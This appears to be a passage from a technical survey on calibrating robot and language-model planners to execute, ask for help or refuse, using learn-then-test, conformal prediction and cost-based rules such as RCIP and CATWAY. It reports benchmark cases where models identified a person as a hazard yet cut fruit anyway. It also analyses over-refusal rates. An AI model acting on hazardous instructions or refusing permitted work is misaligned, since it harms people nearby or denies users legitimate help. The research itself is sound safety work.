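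If a loss can exceed 1, the engineer divides both the loss and the budget by B before testing. Counting a serious injury as 100 ruined microwaves therefore raises the data requirement about a hundredfold here too.

### When nothing passes

If no p-value is small enough, the certified set is empty. The guarantee still holds, because an empty set contains no unsafe settings. The planner should then not act alone at that budget. It can ask, escalate or refuse, or the engineer can keep it out of service.

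Learn then test can return an empty set even when some settings are safe. With fewer than 299 cases and a 1% budget, it cannot certify even a planner that never acts, because the test uses only the recorded losses and no knowledge of how the planner works. An engineer who knows that refusing is harmless in a given kitchen can use refusal as a fallback without testing it.

Safe settings can also fail to be certified when data are plentiful. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated 1,000 settings whose risk followed a V shape, with the lowest point within the 10% budget. With 5,000 cases, neither Bonferroni nor fixed-sequence testing certified any setting. Choosing by average calibration loss alone did select a setting, but without controlling the chance that it was unsafe.

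After an empty result, rewording the planner's safety prompt and testing again on the same cases adds tests that the original δ did not allow for. So does raising the budget until something passes. The engineer should list every prompt and every acceptable budget at the start, or collect new cases for the next attempt.

### Pareto Testing

Fixed-sequence testing needs a good order, which is hard to guess when a planner has several thresholds. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, learn the order from one part of the data, as Angelopoulos and colleagues had already proposed. They also use that part to discard settings not worth testing.

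Suppose an engineer wants to limit harm and false refusals while asking as few questions as possible. The method has four steps:

1. On the first part of the data, estimate all three rates for each setting.
2. Keep the settings on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other setting beats on all three rates.
3. Order them by their combined p-value for the two limits, smallest first.
4. On the second part, run fixed-sequence testing in this order. Of the settings that pass, use the one with the lowest help rate.

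The guarantee holds even if the first part produces a poor order, because the tests use only the second part. However, the split leaves fewer cases for testing. With a 1% budget and δ = 5%, Bonferroni over 100 settings needs at least 757 harmless cases. Pareto Testing could use 458 of these to find the order and the remaining 299 to test, which is the minimum for a single setting.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tried Pareto Testing on a language model that saved computation by skipping words, layers and other components. They chose among 6,480 combinations of thresholds to minimize computation while limiting the loss of accuracy. On all five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those from any other method with a guarantee. Ordering the settings by p-value alone did worse, because many settings were about equally accurate but needed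 different amounts of computation. Methods that picked the best setting on the calibration data exceeded the limit on accuracy loss more often than the allowed 10% of the time.

The method does not need to try every combination. It gave reasonable results with a standard search algorithm and only 50 evaluations. This would help with a robot, where each evaluation might take hours of trials.

### Stopping early and testing selectively

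Ordinary p-values require the engineer to fix the number of cases in advance. An engineer who checked after every trial and stopped at the first small p-value would certify unsafe settings too often. E-values, which Bai and Ramdas employed to use up leftover budget, allow checking after every trial. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with roulette, where a player who can make money on average has shown that the wheel is not fair.

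Here the bet is against the hypothesis that a setting is unsafe. The engineer starts with a wealth of 1, and each trial with loss L multiplies it by

1 + μ(α − L),

where μ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1/(1 − α). If the setting is unsafe, wealth does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The engineer can therefore look after each trial and certify the setting as soon as its wealth reaches 20, for δ = 5%.

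With a 1% budget and the largest bets, wealth reaches 20 after 299 harmless trials, the same number as before, but one harmful trial erases almost all of it. With μ = 0.5, reaching 20 takes 601 harmless trials, plus about 137 more for each harmful one. For a single setting, then, e-values do not lower the minimum number of trials, but they let the engineer stop when the evidence is sufficient or continue when it is not.

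Sequential tests save more trials when there are many settings and each needs its own trials. In *Adaptive Learn-then-Test*, Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024) use the results so far to choose which settings to test next, and stop once enough have passed. They report the same performance as the original method with a fraction of the testing rounds, both in choosing control policies and in choosing prompts. In an example by Farzaneh and Simeone with 20 settings for a wireless network, the adaptive method usually tested the uncertified setting with the most wealth. With family-wise error control, it took about 335 rounds to find half as many safe settings as random testing found in 2,000 rounds.

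How much a planner would gain from choosing which settings to test depends on what λ changes. If λ is only a threshold on a risk score, one labelled proposal gives the loss at every λ, so choosing saves no labelling. If the settings are different prompts or language models, each one needs its own robot trials, and dropping the bad ones early saves trials.

Some adaptive methods save further trials by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of unsafe settings among those certified. Zecchin and colleagues offer this as an option because family-wise control can leave the certified set empty. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to choose each next test and controls only this rate. Controlling the false discovery rate is a poor fit for a robot that will run on one setting. If one of 20 certified settings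 is unsafe, the false discovery proportion is only 5%, but the engineer will probably want the setting that acts most often, which may well be the unsafe one.

Another way to save is to replace some human labels with an automatic judge. Farzaneh and Simeone describe R-AutoEval, a method that takes the judge's average loss on many unlabelled cases and corrects it with a few cases that people have also labelled. For each human-labelled case, the loss becomes

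judge's average on a batch of unlabelled cases + (human loss − judge's loss on the same case).

The correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the guarantee does not depend on how good the judge is. In a test with 20 settings, a 30% budget and 80 human labels, the method certified 94% of the safe settings, compared with 59% using human labels alone. But Farzaneh and Simeone built the judge by taking the true losses, shrinking their variation and adding a small bias, so it tracked the truth more closely than most real judges of robot safety would.

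The gain may also disappear at a strict budget. The corrected loss can range from −1 to 2, which forces smaller bets. With a 1% budget, certifying one setting takes about 598 human labels instead of 299, even if neither the human labels nor the judge's labels show any harm. A later version, R-AutoEval+, uses the data to adjust how much it relies on the judge. As δ approaches zero, it needs no more human labels than the better of the two approaches.

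## A robot with limits on mistakes and on requests for help

Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP) is a robot planner with separate limits on how often it misses the right action and how often it asks a person for help. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) built RCIP on the learn then test method. This appears to be the first detailed use of that method in a planner of this kind. KnowNo's users can limit only the mistakes, and the robot asks for help as often as that limit requires.

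### From likely intents to actions

In one of the tests, a person has started sorting objects into three bins, one for vegetables, one for toys and one for orange things. The robot has to work out where the next object goes. A carrot is hard because it is both a vegetable and orange. RCIP handles it in four steps:

1. A prediction model scores each possible intent. The carrot gets 0.55 for vegetables, 0.37 for orange things and 0.08 for toys.
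2. The intents whose scores reach a cut-off form a set of likely intents.
3. For each likely intent, a planner works out the best action. These actions form the prediction set.
4. If the set has one action, the robot executes it. If it has several, the robot asks what the person wants and does that. If it has none, the robot stops and the task counts as a failure.

With a cut-off of 0.3, two bins remain for the carrot, so the robot asks.

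RCIP counts actions rather than intents because different intents can call for the same action. In another test, the robot helps a person collect objects around a house. Suppose the robot gives a score of 0.45 to soup and 0.40 to crackers, which are both in the kitchen, and 0.15 to window spray, which is in a supply closet. With a cut-off of 0.35, two intents remain but only one action, going to the kitchen. A planner that counted intents would ask the person which object they meant, even though the robot would go to the kitchen either way.

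RCIP also adds up the scores of intents that share an action. Suppose the scores are 0.40 for window spray, which is in the closet, and 0.25 for soup, 0.20 for crackers and 0.15 for a mug, which are all in the kitchen. The closet then scores 0.40 and the kitchen 0.60. Both pass the cut-off of 0.35, so the robot asks for help. The paper's formula for single-step tasks first drops every intent below the cut-off, which leaves only window spray, so the robot would go to the closet without asking. Its formula for longer tasks adds up the scores of all the intents, which is the better rule.

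### Searching for a cut-off and a temperature

RCIP tunes a second setting, the temperature of the softmax formula, which turns a model's raw outputs into scores that sum to 1. The temperature controls how evenly the scores are spread. Halving it squares every score and rescales the results to sum to 1, which raises the leading intent's score relative to the others.

The temperature never changes which intent leads in a given scene. But it changes how scores compare between scenes, and this matters because one cut-off has to serve them all. Here are two invented scenes, with the score of the right action in bold:

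| Scene | Original scores | Actions at 0.25 or more | Scores at half the temperature | Actions at 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | 0.30, **0.26**, 0.20, 0.14, 0.10 | 2 | 0.40, **0.30**, 0.18, 0.09, 0.04 | 2 |
| Clear | **0.70**, 0.28, 0.02 | 2 | **0.86**, 0.14, 0.00 | 1 |

With the original scores, any cut-off low enough to keep the right action in the unclear scene also keeps a wrong action in the clear one, so the robot asks for help in both. When the temperature is halved, a cut-off of 0.25 keeps the right action in both scenes, and the robot asks for help only in the unclear one.

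Lidard and colleagues search 2,000 cut-offs and five temperatures together, which makes 10,000 settings. Each setting has two risks:

- the missed-action rate, P(the best action for the person's true intent is not in the set)
- the help rate, P(the set has more than one action)

RCIP tests whether a setting meets both limits at once, using the larger of the two p-values and fixed-sequence testing from several starting points. When the researchers tightened both limits in one of the simulations, no setting passed.

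The paper's Hoeffding-Bentkus formula has a maximum where it should have the minimum of R̂ and α. Anyone who copied it could certify settings whose risk is far over the limit. The reported success rates are close to their targets, so the researchers' code presumably has the right formula.

### Tasks with several steps

Like KnowNo, RCIP calibrates on whole tasks, and it gives each task the lowest confidence score that the right action received at any step. If the right actions scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.45 and 0.7, the task scores 0.45. Each step in a calibration task is scored after the robot has taken the right action at every earlier step.

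The robot sees the scenes one at a time, so it cannot build a prediction set for the whole task in advance. It can apply the same cut-off c at each step instead, because the lowest score g reaches the cut-off exactly when all of them do:

min over t of g_t ≥ c if and only if g_t ≥ c at every step t.

The step-by-step sets therefore contain the same action sequences as the set for the whole task, so the limit on missed actions applies to the whole task. This is demanding, because a 15% limit over six steps would allow a miss rate of only about 2.7% per step if the steps were independent.

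Other planners calibrate the same way. Wang and colleagues use the model's worst error over a whole mission. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into temporal logic, builds each calibration prompt from the correct answers to all earlier prompts.

The help rate needs an extra allowance. Calibration measures it only on tasks where every earlier action was right. After a wrong action, the robot may face scenes unlike any in the calibration set, and nothing limits how often it asks there. In the worst case, it asks for help in every such task. If α₁ is the limit on missed actions and α₂ the calibrated limit on help, then

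P(the robot asks for help or misses an action) ≤ α₁ + α₂.

An engineer who wants the robot to ask for help in at most 30% of tasks and allows a 15% rate of missed actions therefore has to calibrate the help rate to 15%. Some combinations of limits are impossible. The paper illustrates RCIP with a user who accepts failure in 20% of cases and will help in at most 10%. For a task with several steps, these limits would require calibrating the help rate to zero, which no test can certify.

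The same addition applies to any other risk, including harm. With a 15% limit on missed actions, calibrating harm to 1% guarantees only that harm occurs in at most 16% of tasks.

### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Lidard and colleagues tested RCIP in four domains, each with 400 calibration scenarios and δ = 0.01. Collecting the scenarios for the real robots took about eight hours.

- **Hallway Navigation** (simulated). Two cars swap ends of a room by way of five narrow hallways. A simulated human picks a hallway at random, and the robot car must avoid it. The robot predicts the choice ten times per task.
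- **Social Navigation** (simulated). A four-legged robot and a person visit a series of objects in a cluttered house. The robot must find the person and stay a metre away, and the person picks a new object six times.
- **Open-Category Sorting** (real arm). This is the task with the carrot. GPT-4V, a 2024 model that accepts images, scores the bins.
- **Bimanual Sorting** (two real arms). The robot takes one object from the person and places it in one of five bins. An intent is any combination of acceptable bins, so there are 31.

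The results in percent, with KnowNo choosing from the same list of intents, were:

| Domain | Target | RCIP: success | RCIP: help | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: help | Never asking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway Navigation | 85 | 86 | 27 | 87 | 58 | 59 |
| Social Navigation | 85 | 86 | 0 | 88 | 58 | 61 |
| Open-Category Sorting | 75 | 76 | 87 | 75 | 98 | 58 |
| Bimanual Sorting | 75 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 93 | 40 |

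RCIP asked for help less often than KnowNo in every domain, at about the same success rate. The last column helps to judge how well RCIP chose when to ask. If a robot's best guess is right in 59% of tasks, it must ask in at least 27% of tasks to reach 86% success, because asking in one more task can add at most one success. RCIP asked at this minimum rate in the hallways. In the two sorting domains, the minimum would be 18% and 35%, but RCIP asked in 87% and 85% of tasks, so GPT-4V's scores evidently did little to separate its right guesses from its wrong ones.

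RCIP never asked for help in Social Navigation, so questions cannot explain why its success rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of the robot that never asks. Lidard and colleagues credit the temperature and the fact that several intents can share an action. Adding up scores could change the robot's best guess, as in the example with the closet and the kitchen. But the paper does not test this effect separately, so the drop in help from 58% to zero is weak evidence of how well RCIP chooses its questions. In the hallways with a better prediction model, success similarly rose from 68% to 87% with help in only 4% of tasks.

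The table also does not test the 99% confidence level. With 400 scenarios, learn then test certifies a setting for a 15% limit only if it misses the right action in about 40 scenarios (10%) or fewer. A certified robot should then succeed about 90% of the time, but every RCIP success rate is within a percentage point of its target, probably because the researchers held the missed-action rate fixed across methods to compare the amount of help.

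As with KnowNo, the guarantee covers the plan but not its execution. In 30 trials of Bimanual Sorting, the arms completed 67% of tasks, although the plan was right in 75%. When the gripper slips, the robot also ends up in a scene that calibration did not cover.

### A hazardous intent passes through

RCIP's planner can include safety constraints, such as keeping clear of a person, when it computes the best action for an intent. But the statistical guarantee only limits how often the robot misses that action, and it assumes that the action is safe.

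If a person wants a metal bowl in the microwave and the robot first asks "metal or plastic?", the question counts toward RCIP's help rate but not its missed-action rate. If the robot microwaves the bowl without asking, the case counts as a complete success.

RCIP passes hazardous intents on to the robot slightly more often than KnowNo does. When the right option is missing from a set of several, the person stops the robot in KnowNo, whereas in RCIP the person states the intent and the robot acts on it. Lidard and colleagues assume that people are cooperative and can say what they want, which is reasonable for a task like sorting carrots.

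To limit harm as well, someone would have to label which possible actions are harmful in each calibration scenario. The learn-then-test method could then limit harm from the robot's actions as a third risk, alongside mistakes and requests for help, as long as the loss also counts harm that occurs after a person answers a request.

Adding a limit on harm would not be enough by itself. A robot that rarely misses the intended action also carries out most hazardous requests, so no setting could meet a strict limit unless such requests are very rare. The planner also needs a hazard check that can refuse or escalate, and the check has to run again after the person answers the robot's question. The calibration labels have to mark refusals and escalations of hazardous requests as correct. Escalations should not count toward the help rate. Otherwise, a strict limit on questions would make the robot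 less likely to call someone who could prevent an accident.

With only 400 single-step scenarios and δ = 0.01, learn then test could not certify a limit below about 1.1%, even if none of the scenarios ended in harm.

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for robot arms, records some of the information that RCIP's calibration data lack: which hazard a model identifies, whether it calls for help and whether the task ends safely. In one fruit-cutting task, three models, all now old, identified a person as the hazard and cut anyway without calling for help. GPT-4o did this in 12 of 100 episodes, and GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B did it in all 100. A label for intent alone would not have shown this failure.

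### Testing complete runs

RCIP has to add its budgets together because it calibrates only on tasks where every earlier action was right. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running every calibration task from start to finish at every candidate threshold, so the results include whatever follows from a wrong action. The robot's model turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. A second model estimates how far each movement is from what an expert would do, and the expert takes over when the estimate is too high.

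The method uses Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction to certify thresholds for the task-failure rate, then picks the certified threshold that needs the least help, but it does not put a limit on help. In simulation, the robot reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. With one of the three models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0% while the expert chose 49% of the actions. When the robot asked for help equally often but at random, success was 65.5%, so the timing of the requests mattered.

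An engineer could limit harm in the same way by recording whether each complete run causes any harm. The risk over a whole run would then stay within a 1% limit instead of growing to 16%. However, testing 100 thresholds on 400 tasks requires 40,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but barely feasible in a real kitchen.

### When to act, ask or learn

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, criticize KnowNo and RCIP for assuming that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their system samples ten possible movement sequences from the robot's control policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A language model then scores how well each description fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The prediction set determines what happens next:

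- If it contains one movement sequence, the robot executes it.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question, updates the instruction with the answer and checks again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the robot later learns from the corrections.

The system uses conformal prediction on whole tasks, so it guarantees coverage on average and sets no limit on the robot's questions. Yuan and colleagues require the prediction set to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo requires only one when several exist. If an instruction fits two drawers equally well, the set has to contain both, and the robot has to ask which one is meant instead of choosing the one it ranks highest.

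Calibration used 80 tasks and a target of 85%. In one test, a physical robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins. On 20 ambiguous instructions, an earlier system without calibration succeeded 50% of the time. Asking calibrated questions raised this to 65%, and learning from corrections raised it to 80%. The final success rate was 85% when clear instructions were included. It was somewhat lower when the task was to insert a block into a hole. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate and the descriptions complete.

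"None of the above" means that the robot lacks the ability to do what was asked, not that it refuses. If the robot can put a metal bowl in the microwave and the instruction clearly asks for it, the set contains that one action and the robot executes it. If the robot cannot do it yet, it asks the person to take over and then learns how.

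## Choosing between executing, asking and refusing

A planner that can refuse as well as ask needs one threshold for how likely a hazard must be before it refuses, and another for how unlikely it must be before it acts. Engineers can set these thresholds in two principled ways. They can assign a loss to every kind of mistake and have the planner choose the response with the lowest expected loss. Or they can set a limit for each kind of mistake and use calibration data to certify settings that stay within all the limits.

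### A price on every mistake

CATWAY, the robot decision rule that penalizes asking about unsafe instructions, takes the first approach. Derner sorts instructions into four conditions:

- clear: the robot can and may carry it out, and it has one reasonable reading
- ambiguous: it has several reasonable readings
- infeasible: the robot lacks an object, a location or an ability that it needs
- unsafe: it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without the authority to give it

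A language model's answers supply a probability for each condition, and the robot's operator supplies a cost for each response:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The planner weights each row by the four probabilities and picks the response with the lowest total. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. Executing then costs 20(1 − p) on average, and asking costs p + 2(1 − p). Executing is cheaper when

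20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), or p > 18/19,

which is about 94.7%. If the alternative is that the instruction is ambiguous, executing costs 5(1 − p) and asking costs p, so the planner executes when p is above 5/6, or 83.3%. A planner that is 90% sure an instruction is clear will therefore act if the remaining doubt is about which cup the person means, and ask if the doubt is about safety.

With all four conditions in play, the planner executes when

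p(clear) > 5 · p(ambiguous) + 2 · p(infeasible) + 18 · p(unsafe),

and refuses when 4 · p(infeasible) + 5 · p(unsafe) > 3. Everything in between leads to a question. If the only doubt is about safety, the planner asks whenever the probability of "unsafe" is between about 5% and 60%. That is a wide range for a response that does little about hazards. Raising the cost of an unsafe execution from 20 to 100 does not narrow it from above, because the boundary for refusing depends only on the costs of asking and refusing. The planner asks more and refuses no more often than before.

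If the probabilities are accurate, no other rule has a lower average loss than this one, because it picks the response with the lowest expected loss for each instruction. An operator can change a loss value and see the effect at once, without collecting new data. The planner also always has an answer, whereas a set of budgets may be impossible to meet.

Even with accurate probabilities, the rule can execute an instruction that has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and it does not limit how many such instructions it executes. The penalties also let mistakes offset each other. In Derner's table, one executed unsafe instruction counts as much as five refused clear ones, so a planner would improve its score by executing one more unsafe instruction if that avoided six needless refusals.

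### Getting usable probabilities

A simple way to estimate the probabilities is to put the same question to the model ten times and count the votes. Unfortunately, the ten answers are usually identical. In Derner's calibration data they agreed on 74% to 98% of instructions, depending on the model. Ten votes out of ten do not mean certainty, so the method adds a small number ν of imaginary votes to each condition. After ten votes for "clear",

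p(clear) = (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν),

and each of the other conditions gets ν / (10 + 4ν).

With these costs, a planner that relies on votes alone executes after a unanimous "clear" only if ν is below 5/12, or about 0.417. For the open-weight model Gemma 4, run without a reasoning step, the calibration data gave ν = 0.447. This put the estimated probability of "clear" at 88.6%, slightly too low to execute, so the planner asked about every clear instruction. At ν = 0.398, the next value down in the search, the probability would have been 89.7% and the planner would have executed them all. In two new settings, using this lower value would have lowered the average cost per instruction from 0.271 to 0.039.

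CATWAY avoids this cliff by also asking the model to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression (a standard formula for turning several measurements into probabilities) combines these scores with the vote. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and used it unchanged in all the tests. Each decision takes eleven model answers.

### How CATWAY performed

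The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4), each with and without a short reasoning step, which gives six configurations. There were 441 household instructions, 181 for an assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a navigation benchmark by other researchers. No robot moved, because the tests covered only the decision. Derner compared CATWAY with several other methods:

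- a direct prompt, which asks the model whether to execute, ask or refuse
- a cost-aware prompt, which also states the table of costs
- an unguarded agent, which writes a plan and can ask or refuse in it
- a conformal set rule, which builds a prediction set from the ten votes

The average costs per instruction were:

| Method | Model answers per decision | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV | Unsafe instructions executed, of 852 |
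|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 5 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 3 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1 |

On household instructions, CATWAY had a significantly lower cost than each of the last three methods in all six configurations. On the other two sets, its cost was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. The cost-aware prompt came close to CATWAY on those two sets in four configurations, three of which used a reasoning step.

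The last column covers 142 unsafe instructions in each of the six configurations. CATWAY refused 849 of the 852 at once, asked about three and executed none, though a method with a true failure rate of 2% could plausibly have no failures in 142 instructions. The direct prompt executed only one, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is safest. The prompts listed the robot's safety rules, and in the new settings every unsafe instruction broke a numbered rule from that list. Most of CATWAY's advantage must therefore come from ambiguous and infeasible instructions. However, CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the direct prompt.

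The conformal set rule is the fairest comparison for CATWAY because both used the same labelled data. Its prediction set contains conditions instead of actions, with a coverage target of 85%. The planner executes if the set contains only "clear", refuses if every condition in it is "infeasible" or "unsafe", and otherwise asks. On household instructions, CATWAY had significantly lower costs in only two of the six configurations, both without a reasoning step. Outside the household, the two methods did not differ significantly, even though the conformal rule does not use the costs.

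Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only calibration results, but defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing some test results. The household advantage is therefore somewhat less certain than the significance tests suggest.

### Thresholds set by hand

Earlier robot systems with these three outcomes use thresholds their designers chose. The system that comes with TRUST-NAV has a language model score an instruction for ambiguity, references to things that do not exist and contradictions with the map. By default, it executes the instruction if a weighted sum of the scores is at most 0.30, asks a question if the sum is above 0.30 and up to 0.70, and rejects the instruction if the sum is higher. One very bad score may not raise the sum enough for rejection. For example, a request to go to a piano that is not there might score 0.9 for missing objects and 0 for the rest, giving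 a sum of 0.36, so the system would ask a pointless question. Sobczak and colleagues therefore added a ceiling for each score, and this request exceeds the one for missing objects.

Their system asked for clarification on 88% of ambiguous instructions, compared with 78% for a plain language-model planner, and rejected 97% of contradictory ones, compared with 87%. But it chose correctly on only 72% of valid multi-step instructions, compared with 93% for the plain planner, which was slightly ahead overall. None of the three scores measures physical danger, and the researchers leave calibrating the thresholds to future work. Derner tried the decision rule on the assembly cell and the delivery robot with the settings from the researchers' experiment code, which executes only up to 0.10. The average cost was 0.17, more than three times CATWAY's.

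SafeGate relies on rules more than on scores. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, have a language model look for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards in the task, the surroundings and the person the robot serves. The system then applies fixed rules in order:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, as with throwing a knife at someone, reject the command.
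2. If nobody knows whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask.
3. If a hazard matches none of the templates in the system's library, stop until someone writes a template for it.
4. If critical information is missing, or the model is unsure about a critical hazard, ask.
5. Otherwise, authorize the command, with conditions for the robot to check as it works.

The order makes sense because SafeGate checks for unpreventable hazards before it asks the user anything. The third rule is close to escalation, since answering a question cannot resolve the case. But SafeGate asks the user to write the missing template, and the user may be the one who wants the hazardous action.

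On a benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate with GPT-4o authorized 93% of the safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, but it asked about only 28% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o with a single prompt also authorized no unsafe commands. It asked about 91% of the ambiguous commands and 48% of the safe ones. Obi and colleagues say SafeGate could resolve some ambiguous commands by reasoning, although the benchmark's correct response to them is "ask for more information."

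A hand-set threshold can differ between settings. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a filter that decides whether to execute, ask about or refuse a software agent's actions, has one adjustable threshold. The best balance between needless and missed interruptions came at 0.78 for a service that manages identities, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, with no guaranteed error rate at any of these values.

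### Conformal sets with three outcomes

Outside robotics, researchers have used conformal calibration to choose among three outcomes. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a system that checks whether portraits meet the rules for identity documents. The system accepts the photo if the prediction set contains only "compliant" and rejects it if the set contains only "violation". If the set contains both or is empty, someone takes the photo again. The researchers also tried a rule that assigns a loss of 10 to a missed violation and 1 to a false alarm. For several of the criteria, no pair of thresholds met the required tolerance, so they used a fixed band between 0.4 and 0.6 instead.

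One of the conformal methods in that study calibrates each class separately, which would suit a planner. Suppose the set includes "unsafe" for at least 99% of unsafe instructions and "clear" for at least 95% of clear ones. The planner executes only when the set is exactly "clear", so it executes at most 1% of unsafe instructions. It refuses only when "clear" is missing, so it refuses at most 5% of clear ones. Both limits hold on average over calibration sets, and each applies to its own class instead of to all instructions together. The limits cannot conflict, because the planner asks whenever the set contains both "clear" and "unsafe".

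The method's weakness is that it doesn't limit the number of questions and counts asking about an unsafe instruction as a success. Repeating the request for the metal bowl gives the robot no new information about metal, whereas a second photo gives the photo system new evidence. A 1% limit also requires 99 unsafe calibration cases, and Derner's calibration set had 95.

Calibrating all classes together is easier but can fail on the most dangerous cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines medical systems that release low-risk patients without review. If everyone's risk score is lowered because a condition is rare in a new population, more patients count as low-risk, including some who have the condition, while the threshold still reflects the healthy majority. A planner could make the same mistake if its designers lowered its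 hazard probabilities for a safer home but kept the old threshold.

### A worked calibration with three budgets

The learn then test method can certify limits on several mistakes at once. Suppose a household planner gives every instruction a hazard score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold t, the planner refuses or escalates. Below t, it counts the plausible actions, meaning the top-scoring action and any others that reach a second threshold. It executes the action if there is only one and asks if there are several.

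The engineer has 1,000 labelled instructions, of which 60 are hazardous. With t = 0.3, the planner responds as follows:

| Response | Hazardous instructions | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses or escalates | 57 | 30 |
| Asks | 1 | 300 |
| Executes | 2 | 610, of which 70 wrongly |

Each kind of mistake has its own budget, as a share of all instructions. The p-values come from the Hoeffding formula, exp(−n · h(R̂, α)):

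| Mistake | Cases | Observed rate | Budget | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed hazard | 2 | 0.2% | 1% | 0.008 |
| Wrong but harmless action | 70 | 7% | 10% | 0.004 |
| False refusal or escalation | 30 | 3% | 5% | 0.008 |

The combined p-value is the largest of the three, 0.008. With a failure probability δ of 5%, the setting passes if the procedure reaches it. A Bonferroni correction over 100 settings would require a p-value of at most 0.0005, so the setting would fail.

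The strongest argument for certifying budgets is that the guarantee does not depend on the quality of the scores. If the hazard score is poor, no useful setting will pass, but a setting that exceeds one of its budgets still has at most a 5% chance of being certified. Budgets also mean that nobody has to decide how many needless questions are acceptable to prevent one fire, and they are limits that a safety officer can check against records.

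The certificate still covers only what the engineer chose to limit. If hazardous executions were limited to 1% of all instructions, the planner could carry out one in six of the hazardous instructions, since those make up 6% of the total. The number of questions has no limit. The planner asked about 30% of instructions, and a planner that asked about everything it did not refuse would take no wrong but harmless actions as long as people answered correctly. The engineer should therefore add a limit on the help rate or choose the certified setting with the fewest questions.

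### Where to start testing

When harm is the only risk, fixed-sequence testing naturally starts with the most cautious setting. With a budget for false refusals, that is the worst place to start. These are invented results for the same planner at other values of t, with the second cut-off held fixed:

| Hazard threshold t | Executed hazards | Wrong harmless actions | False refusals | Combined p-value |
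|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (refuses everything) | 0 | 0 | 940 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 55 | 120 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 66 | 45 | 0.76 |
| **0.3** | **2** | **70** | **30** | **0.008** |
| **0.4** | **3** | **73** | **20** | **0.033** |
| 0.5 | 9 | 75 | 12 | 0.95 |
| never refuses | 59 | 78 | 0 | 1 |

A planner that refuses everything refuses all 940 harmless instructions, so it fails the first test and the procedure stops. The engineer gets no certified setting, even though t = 0.3 and t = 0.4 would both pass. Starting from the other end also fails, because a planner that never refuses exceeds the harm budget.

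The engineer has to choose a starting point somewhere in the middle without using the test data. One option is to learn the order from separate cases, as Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues do in Pareto Testing. Another is to use several starting points. With five, each gets a fifth of δ, or 1%, and t = 0.3 would still pass with its p-value of 0.008. The starting point is easier to choose for the second cut-off. At a middling t, the engineer can begin with a planner that asks about everything it does not refuse, then gradually reduce how much it asks.

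The engineer can also certify only the harm budget. The tests can then run from t = 0 upwards, and they pass every threshold in the table up to 0.4, which the engineer picks because it has the fewest false refusals. Its false-refusal rate of 2% is only an estimate, but a household may accept that more readily than an uncertified rate of harm.

### Costs within the budgets

The two approaches work well together because a system like CATWAY can supply probabilities to use as scores, and certified thresholds can set how much risk to accept. In the worked example, the hazard score could be CATWAY's estimated probability of "unsafe". The certificate holds even if this estimate is badly off, but a good estimate gives hazardous and harmless instructions very different scores, so the planner can meet the same budgets with fewer refusals and questions.

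*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) presents a system that chooses between answering a question and deferring to a person. A small model answers a multiple-choice question and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. A calibration step converts that number into something closer to a true probability, and the system defers if the result is below a threshold. The threshold comes with a finite-sample certificate for the error rate on the questions that the system doesn't defer.

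The engineer can also use penalties to choose between settings that have passed. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a wrong action, 4 for a false refusal and 20 for an executed hazard, and questions are not counted. The total for the 1,000 instructions is 510 at t = 0.3 and 505 at t = 0.4, so the engineer would choose 0.4. If the penalty for an executed hazard is 50 instead, the totals are 570 and 595, and 0.3 is better. The total at t = 0.2 would be lower, at 560, but that setting fails the test for false refusals.

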